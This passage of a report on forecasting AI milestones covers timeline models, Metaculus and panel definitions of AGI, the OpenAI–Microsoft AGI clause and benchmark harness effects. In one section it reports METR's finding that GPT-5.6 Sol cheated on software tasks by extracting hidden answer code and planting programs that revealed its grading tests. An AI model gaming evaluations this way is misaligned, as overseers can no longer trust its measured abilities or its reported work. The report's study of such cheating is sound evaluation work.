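where *L* is the amount of human labour, *C* is computing power and *S* is the efficiency of the software so far. The exponent α is small because extra labour has diminishing returns. With α = 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, a hundredfold gain in labour multiplies research output by only about 2.5. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

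Kwa also assumes that *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Suppose AI could automate half the tasks at the start of 2026, and that each 17-fold increase in effective compute moves it one step along the curve, to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and then 99.3%. (Kwa's range for a step is roughly 4.5-fold to 67-fold.) With computing power growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. A step then takes about 13 months, and AI reaches the fifth in mid-2031. Kwa starts most simulations below 50% and expects computing power to grow more slowly after 2029. His median for 99% automation is later, in 2032. (He gives it as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another.)

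He deliberately made the model conservative by assuming that AI never automates *all* the tasks and never gets superhuman research taste that would make research much more efficient. Most simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. He concludes that extremely powerful AI doesn't depend on the more dramatic assumptions in the AI Futures Model.

But Kwa's model can't replace the AI Futures milestones. It treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it has no separate dates for an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher, and Kwa doesn't use it to forecast takeoff. It also matters which tasks are in the remaining 1%. A company that has automated 99% of its tasks but still needs people to choose research directions is in a very different position from one that needs them only to sign purchase orders.

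### The parameter that moves a date by 21 years

Kwa's main complaint about the AI Futures Model was about time horizons. The model's original version forecast when the automated coder would arrive by extending the growth in METR's time horizons to the length that full coding automation would require. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and according to Kwa, changing it could move the forecast from 2028 to 2049.

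A simplified example shows why it matters so much. Suppose AI has a time horizon of two hours and the next doubling takes four months. The table shows how many months the horizon would take to reach one working year (2,000 hours) and 125 working years.

| | One working year (10 doublings) | 125 working years (17 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes four months | 40 months | 68 months |
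| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 26 months | 33 months |

In the second row, AI would reach an infinite time horizon in only 40 months. The AI Futures Project thinks this kind of growth is more likely, since AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. But the early doublings look similar in both rows, so forecasters can't yet easily tell which row is right.

Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle the matter and that rough estimates of uplift, the speed-up people get from AI, could give a much narrower range. One of the AI Futures Model's developers doubted this, because there was little evidence about how large uplift was or how it was growing. Kwa replied that even rough figures ruled out the slowest scenarios. If AI had automated at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the curve was too steep for a date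 as late as 2049. He had derived the 37.5% from an uplift of 1.6 on the project's website, but that number was outdated and should have been 1.8. The correction helped his argument slightly, but it also showed that both sides were working from guesses. They agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better measure by the end of 2026.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made extrapolating uplift its preferred forecasting method. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus one, the extra work AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift in coding was 2, that the extra work doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The extra work then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is about May 2028.

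The same calculation shows how much the date depends on the choice of evidence:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Source of the figure | Months to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's later study | 44 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's later study | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey in April | 13 |

The dates run from September 2027 to April 2030, a much narrower range than 2028 to 2049, so Kwa was right to that extent. But the developer's doubts about the evidence were also reasonable. Every row assumes that the extra work doubles every five months, which Kokotajlo based partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. He argues that exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect the trend much unless it grew with each survey. If the doubling time were a year, the first row would give nine years instead of less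 than four.

### Where Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree

In spring 2026, with the version of the model based on time horizons, Kokotajlo's median settings gave June 2028 for an automated coder and Lifland's gave November 2029. When a reader asked why, Lifland put his own values into Kokotajlo's settings one at a time:

| Settings | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
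| Time horizons now double every 4.5 months, not every 4 | October 2028 |
| Also, an automated coder needs a time horizon of 125 years, not one year | December 2029 |
| Lifland's | November 2029 |

The whole gap comes from two numbers on which the two men differ. Their disagreement about how long a time horizon an automated coder needs accounts for the larger part, fourteen months. They mostly agree about how fast AI is improving.

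Lifland thinks the difference arises partly because Kokotajlo would accept a less reliable AI. They also count the length of a task differently when many people share the work. If 125 engineers spend a year on an operating system, that could count as a one-year task or a 125-year one. A clearer definition of task length might settle this, but better data on AI wouldn't.

Most of their disagreement about takeoff comes from a different parameter, the speed at which AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo set it at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's settings lengthens the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Researchers can test research taste directly, and by August a forthcoming study by P-Zero Research had led Lifland to raise his value to 2.3. Preliminary results from the same group suggested that Claude Opus 5 equalled human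 experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjust the model's output to fit intuitions it doesn't capture. Lifland says that Kokotajlo's intuition, from looking at recent coding agents, is that an automated coder will arrive in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland's own is that it will take longer. Even so, someone who trusts one of them more on coding and the other more on research taste can combine their settings, which would be impossible if each had given only a date for "AGI".

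### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before changed these forecasts within a week. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone accounted for a 1.7x speed-up. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

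Lifland and colleagues point out that making all AI progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's rough formula, a 1.7x overall speed-up implies a labour acceleration of about 3.3x, so Anthropic's best internal models may have passed his 3x level. His private estimate, cited in the August update, had been only 1.7x.

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November he and all his co-authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

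| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help to research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

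The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company and several use METR's estimate directly. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3. The February date also comes from the small fraction of simulations that matched the new finding. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, warned of possible errors, and reached no firm conclusion about why their August model had been wrong.

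Outsiders can't check the most important input either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report and, according to Infobae, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also heard that research at Anthropic advances mainly through AI-assisted rather than fully autonomous work. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Such AI is far less capable than a superhuman AI researcher, though at this rate of improvement it might reach that level soon.

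The forecasts also depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Until August, the AI Futures Project's documentation implied that its dates allowed for political delays, but some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. The project now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. AI companies are pausing training and calling for a slower pace, so the actual dates could be considerably later even if the forecasts are right.

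In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He says people who discuss timelines are often talking about different things, yet he uses "superintelligence" for AI that can automate all of AI research or do all digital tasks. The AI Futures Project reserves the term for AI well beyond either of these levels.

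Lifland was more careful on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 podcast about the scenario his group had published the year before. When the host asked why it had superhuman AI arriving in 2027, Lifland asked whether "superhuman" meant better than the top human at every task, and explained that the answer depends on the milestone. When the group began writing, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 for AGI but may have been 2030 for superintelligence.

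## Writing resolution criteria and judging whether a threshold is reached

Forecasters who agree on a milestone still need written rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding whether AI has reached it. They can check these criteria with the *clairvoyance test*, an idea from decision analysis. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future could settle it without asking the forecasters what they meant.

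"Will AI be able to do most office work by 2030?" fails the clairvoyance test because a clairvoyant who knew every email and invoice of 2030 would still have to ask how much work counts as "most" and how many mistakes the AI may make. She could answer "Will METR publish a 50% time horizon above 100 hours for any model before 2030?" just by looking through METR's publications, so that question passes.

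The words "be able to" cause another problem, because the clairvoyant knows what will happen but not necessarily what would have happened. If nobody ever asks an AI to run a payroll department, no future fact shows whether it could have. A forecaster who cares about ability therefore has to specify a trial and say what happens to the question if nobody runs it.

A question can pass the test and still be useless. "Will the head of Nvidia write before 2027 that AGI has arrived?" passes, and the answer is yes, because Jensen Huang did so in September 2026. But the question is only about what Huang writes, so the answer doesn't establish whether AGI has arrived.

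### Listed tests

The forecasting site Metaculus settles its two main AGI questions with lists of tests. Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, posed the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots
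- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what the pronouns in ambiguous sentences refer to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages
- learn the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

Even this list failed the clairvoyance test at first. Metaculus staff had to announce how they interpreted the Loebner standard.

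The "first general AI" question is harder. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces part of it as it stood in March 2026. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, using text, images and audio. It must be able to control a robot that assembles a model Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions in many subjects. Another description on Longterm Wiki includes a fourth condition, which is to solve 90% of the APPS coding problems at the first attempt.

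That other description also requires at least 75% in every exam subject, while the March copy mentions only the average. A model that averaged 92% but scored 60% in law would fail under that description and pass under the March copy. Anyone who cites a forecast should keep a copy of the rules as they stood on the day of citation.

A public demonstration can resolve the question, and so can a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the conditions. Otherwise, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. Relying on the developers' statement is convenient but lets a company help decide whether its own product counts as AGI.

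In late October 2026, Metaculus showed these forecasts, which the table compares with those of a year earlier:

| Question | Median, October 2025 | Median, October 2026 | Middle half of the forecast, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 |
| First general AI | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 |

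The early end of the forecast range for weakly general AI was already a month in the past. This is possible because the rules date the event to the day when someone first describes the system in public, even if the judges recognise it only later. Forecasters were therefore giving about a 25% chance that a qualifying system had already appeared. To resolve this uncertainty, someone has to test a current model on Montezuma's Revenge. Better predictions about AI won't resolve it, and AI companies have little reason to run the test.

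The medians for the two questions are more than three years apart, and a reader who sees either one reported as "the Metaculus date for AGI" can't tell which it is. The requirement to assemble a model Ferrari may account for much of the gap, since it is the only condition on either list that needs a robot. It is also unclear how many of the roughly 1,900 people who forecast the harder question have read that condition.

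### A vote by a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records (superforecasters), instead asks its panelists to forecast the panel's own opinion. In April and May 2026, panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this to happen if it does (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

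The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree by 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year for agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

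The advantage of a vote over listed tests is that panelists can consider evidence nobody foresaw when the question was written. A vote also passes the clairvoyance test in a way, since a clairvoyant could count the votes. But forecasters have to predict how a panel will judge AI as well as what AI will do, and most members of the 2050 panel won't be people who are on it today. If future panelists are slow to admit that a machine can do their jobs, the question will resolve later than the date AI reached the threshold.

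Panelists also have to remember the definition. A footnote in the institute's own post describes the threshold as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so a panelist who used it would vote yes later.

The same survey shows that a narrower question can give forecasters feedback much sooner. The institute also asked experts to forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts learned within days that they had probably been too cautious, whereas they may wait 24 years to learn the same about their AGI forecasts.

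### A contract

OpenAI and Microsoft had a commercial reason to define AGI. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, so the companies needed to know when "pre-AGI" ended. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that a 2023 agreement had set a financial test. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

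A $100 billion profit threshold is a very odd definition of intelligence. A company could earn that much from a narrow product, such as a cancer drug, while an AI that could do any job might earn its owner almost nothing if four competitors sold the same thing. The threshold makes more sense as a way to divide money, because the investors would have been able to get their full return before their rights ended. Even then, because the wording is "able to generate", a clairvoyant couldn't judge whether the threshold had been reached unless the profits actually arrived.

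The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several things depended on the verdict:

- OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive right of its Azure cloud service to offer OpenAI's models to developers, would last until AGI.
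- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whether or not the panel decided that AGI had been reached. An outside panel was a sensible addition, since a verdict of AGI would benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. But the announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel or what definition they would apply, so people outside the companies had no way to forecast how it would rule.

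On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage, up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.

Many people concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, including Willison, who presents this as his own reading. OpenAI's text clearly removes AGI as a condition affecting the payments and ends the exclusive rights. It doesn't mention the expert panel or the rights to research methods, so it leaves open whether a finding of AGI could still end those rights before 2030. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", which suggests that no part of the clause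 remains, but he was describing a contract the public can't read.

### September 2026: has AGI arrived?

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later date the creation of AGI to this model. A few days later, Huang said "AGI has arrived". Neither man had to convince a panel, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

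The most discussed result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, and some people can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI designed. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew too long.

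The amount of reasoning that testers allow also matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

These figures explain a discrepancy that made some people suspicious. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's score was 98.6% in a draft of the launch announcement and 99.9% in the published version. Both are real results from different effort settings, and OpenAI published the higher one. The choice of setting makes little difference with the Provider Adapter, but it would change the score by 45 points with the Standard harness.

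OpenAI had argued for its kind of harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders. They report that the official harness at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both behaviors raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

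Their argument is good if the aim is to find out what OpenAI's products can do, because a model in ChatGPT keeps its earlier reasoning, just as a person who pushes a block remembers why she pushed it. ARC Prize wants the Standard harness for comparing companies' models, and it also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Either harness is defensible, provided that the scores being compared come from the same one. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the Standard harness. Astra's score with that harness was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

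ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but declined to call it AGI. It had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. By its own standard, then, 99.9% isn't enough, and 62.7% falls short of something an AGI should manage. The benchmark has since become even less useful for spotting AGI. By 22 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed five models from three companies above 97%. (It doesn't state the harness, but it gives Astra 99.95%, so it probably uses the more favourable one.)

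Under the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, the relevant evidence would be about paid work. Astra completed 41.4% of the tasks on AutomationBench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out business processes across several applications. A system that fails more than half of these tasks doesn't look "highly autonomous", but we can't tell whether Astra outperforms office workers without knowing their success rate on the same tasks.

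Live Science also reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA v2, an independent test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. The ranking compares AI models with each other rather than with workers. But if Astra's ability to do paid work made it AGI, GPT-5.6 Sol would have qualified at least as well on this test two months earlier, yet Brockman singled out Astra. OpenAI, which created the original GDPval, didn't publish a score for Astra at launch.

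So the public evidence suggests that Astra doesn't meet the charter's definition. To settle the question, someone would have to decide whether physical work counts, then compare Astra with paid workers on a representative sample of jobs, including long ones.

The Metaculus "first general AI" question shows more clearly what is missing. Astra would probably pass the exam and coding conditions, because their tests date from 2020 and 2021 and are much easier than the research-level mathematics it can do. For the Turing test, the AGI Society cites only evidence from earlier GPT models, and none of the headline results it lists for Astra involves a robot. The Metaculus rules accept a developer's word, but Brockman never claimed that Astra met these conditions, so his remarks don't settle the question either.

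Nobody has shown that Astra is AGI by this definition either, but this one specifies how to test two of the criteria still in question. OpenAI could hire judges, buy a Ferrari kit and have results for those two within weeks.

The critics weren't all applying the same standard either. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was very confident an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, but that would only show that Astra doesn't match *all* human abilities. It could still outperform people at most paid work even if it couldn't tie a shoelace. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and finds that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster,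 which most employers would still find very useful.

### One model, three time horizons

Even when the tasks and harness are fixed, somebody has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. On others, it hid programs in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work.

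METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a forecasting question asked when a model would first reach a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall short under the usual rule but easily pass under either of the others. If time horizons double every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about a year and a half.

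The usual rule of counting cheating as failure seems right for someone who wants to know whether the AI will do the work, since no employer would pay for a solution obtained by cheating. But it can underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which explains the very wide interval. Counting cheating as success measures how good a model is at finding loopholes, which a company's security team might want to know.

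METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR therefore relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. A question that could be resolved only by the published time horizon would have excluded this reasonable judgement.

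A resolution rule should also state whether the central estimate or the whole confidence interval has to pass the threshold. The usual rule gives an interval that extends to 40 hours, so the data don't quite rule out a time horizon of one working week. Requiring the whole interval to pass could delay resolution by a year or more.

### A worked specification

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments reassess their plans when certain things happen, and one of their examples is AI that can autonomously complete software engineering projects lasting several weeks. It is a sensible milestone but fails the clairvoyance test, because she would have to ask which projects, how often and with how much help. Here is one way to write it out:

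| Item | Condition |
|---|---|
| System | One version of one model, with the same harness throughout |
| Reference group | Teams of four software engineers who have each worked at an AI company for at least three years. They use no AI. |
| Tasks | 40 projects that should take such a team four weeks, drawn at random from the current plans of three AI companies that the question names. Testers replace any project the human team can't finish. |
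| Human help | People may tell the AI what they want and answer its questions, but may not write or repair code. |
| Reliability | The AI finishes at least 36 of the 40 projects to a standard that reviewers would accept from a human team. Reviewers don't know who did the work. Any project on which the AI cheats counts as a failure. |
| Cost and time | At most what the human team would cost for four weeks, and at most four weeks |
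| Baseline date | Engineers' pay in 2025, adjusted for inflation |
| Evidence | The code, complete records of the AI's actions and three months of bug reports |
| Judge | Three engineers with no financial interest in the result, whom an outside testing organisation chooses before the trial. The majority decides. |
| If the AI fails | That version can't try again. The company may enter a new version after three months. |
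| If the test fails | If projects leak or the records are incomplete, testers repeat the trial with new projects. If nobody has completed a valid trial by the end of 2030, the judges vote on whatever other evidence exists, and cancel the question if most of them can't tell. |
| Date of the event | The day the successful trial began |

The human teams use no AI because the tools of 2025 may be impossible to recreate by 2029, after companies have withdrawn the old models. Without AI, the teams are slower than real teams were in 2025, which makes the threshold slightly easier to reach, but testers can apply it the same way every year.

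If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, the AI's budget is about $154,000 per project. The human teams for all 40 projects would cost about $6.2 million, which is a lot for a university but very little for a leading AI company.

Forty projects are enough to separate good systems from mediocre ones, though not perfectly. An AI that finishes 95% of such projects in the long run has a 95% chance of passing. The chance is 63% for one that finishes 90% and 8% for one that finishes 80%. If a company could enter the 80% system six times, its chance of passing at least once would rise to 38%, so the ban on second attempts matters. The company could still enter six almost identical versions, which is why each new one has to wait three months.

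The judges should publish the result under each of METR's three ways of counting cheating, even though only one decides the question. They also need the right to publish a verdict the company dislikes. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on private information. In this trial, companies should be able to remove only trade secrets from the report.

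The specification still leaves out a lot, so passing wouldn't prove that an AI was an automated coder. It might deliver forty good four-week projects and be hopeless at maintaining the same code for five years. The biggest practical risk is that no company volunteers. The vote at the end of 2030 covers that case, and forecasters who expect it need to consider the judges as well as the AI.

### Signs of a bad definition

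Some faults are easy to find before anyone makes a forecast:

- Two people who agree about everything an existing model can do disagree about whether it qualifies. It takes ten minutes to try this on two colleagues, and it catches most vague wording.
- The definition says "every" or "all" without exceptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's version covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so if AI masters all of them except diplomacy, diplomats determine the date of AGI.
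- It names a score but not the harness, the budget or the number of attempts.
- The person who declares the result gains or loses money by it.
- A system could meet the conditions without having the ability that matters, as with a cancer drug that earns $100 billion.
- Nobody has a reason to run the test, and the rules don't say what happens if nobody does.
- A small change to an arbitrary number, such as the required reliability, moves the forecast by years. Forecasters should then publish a date for each of several values.
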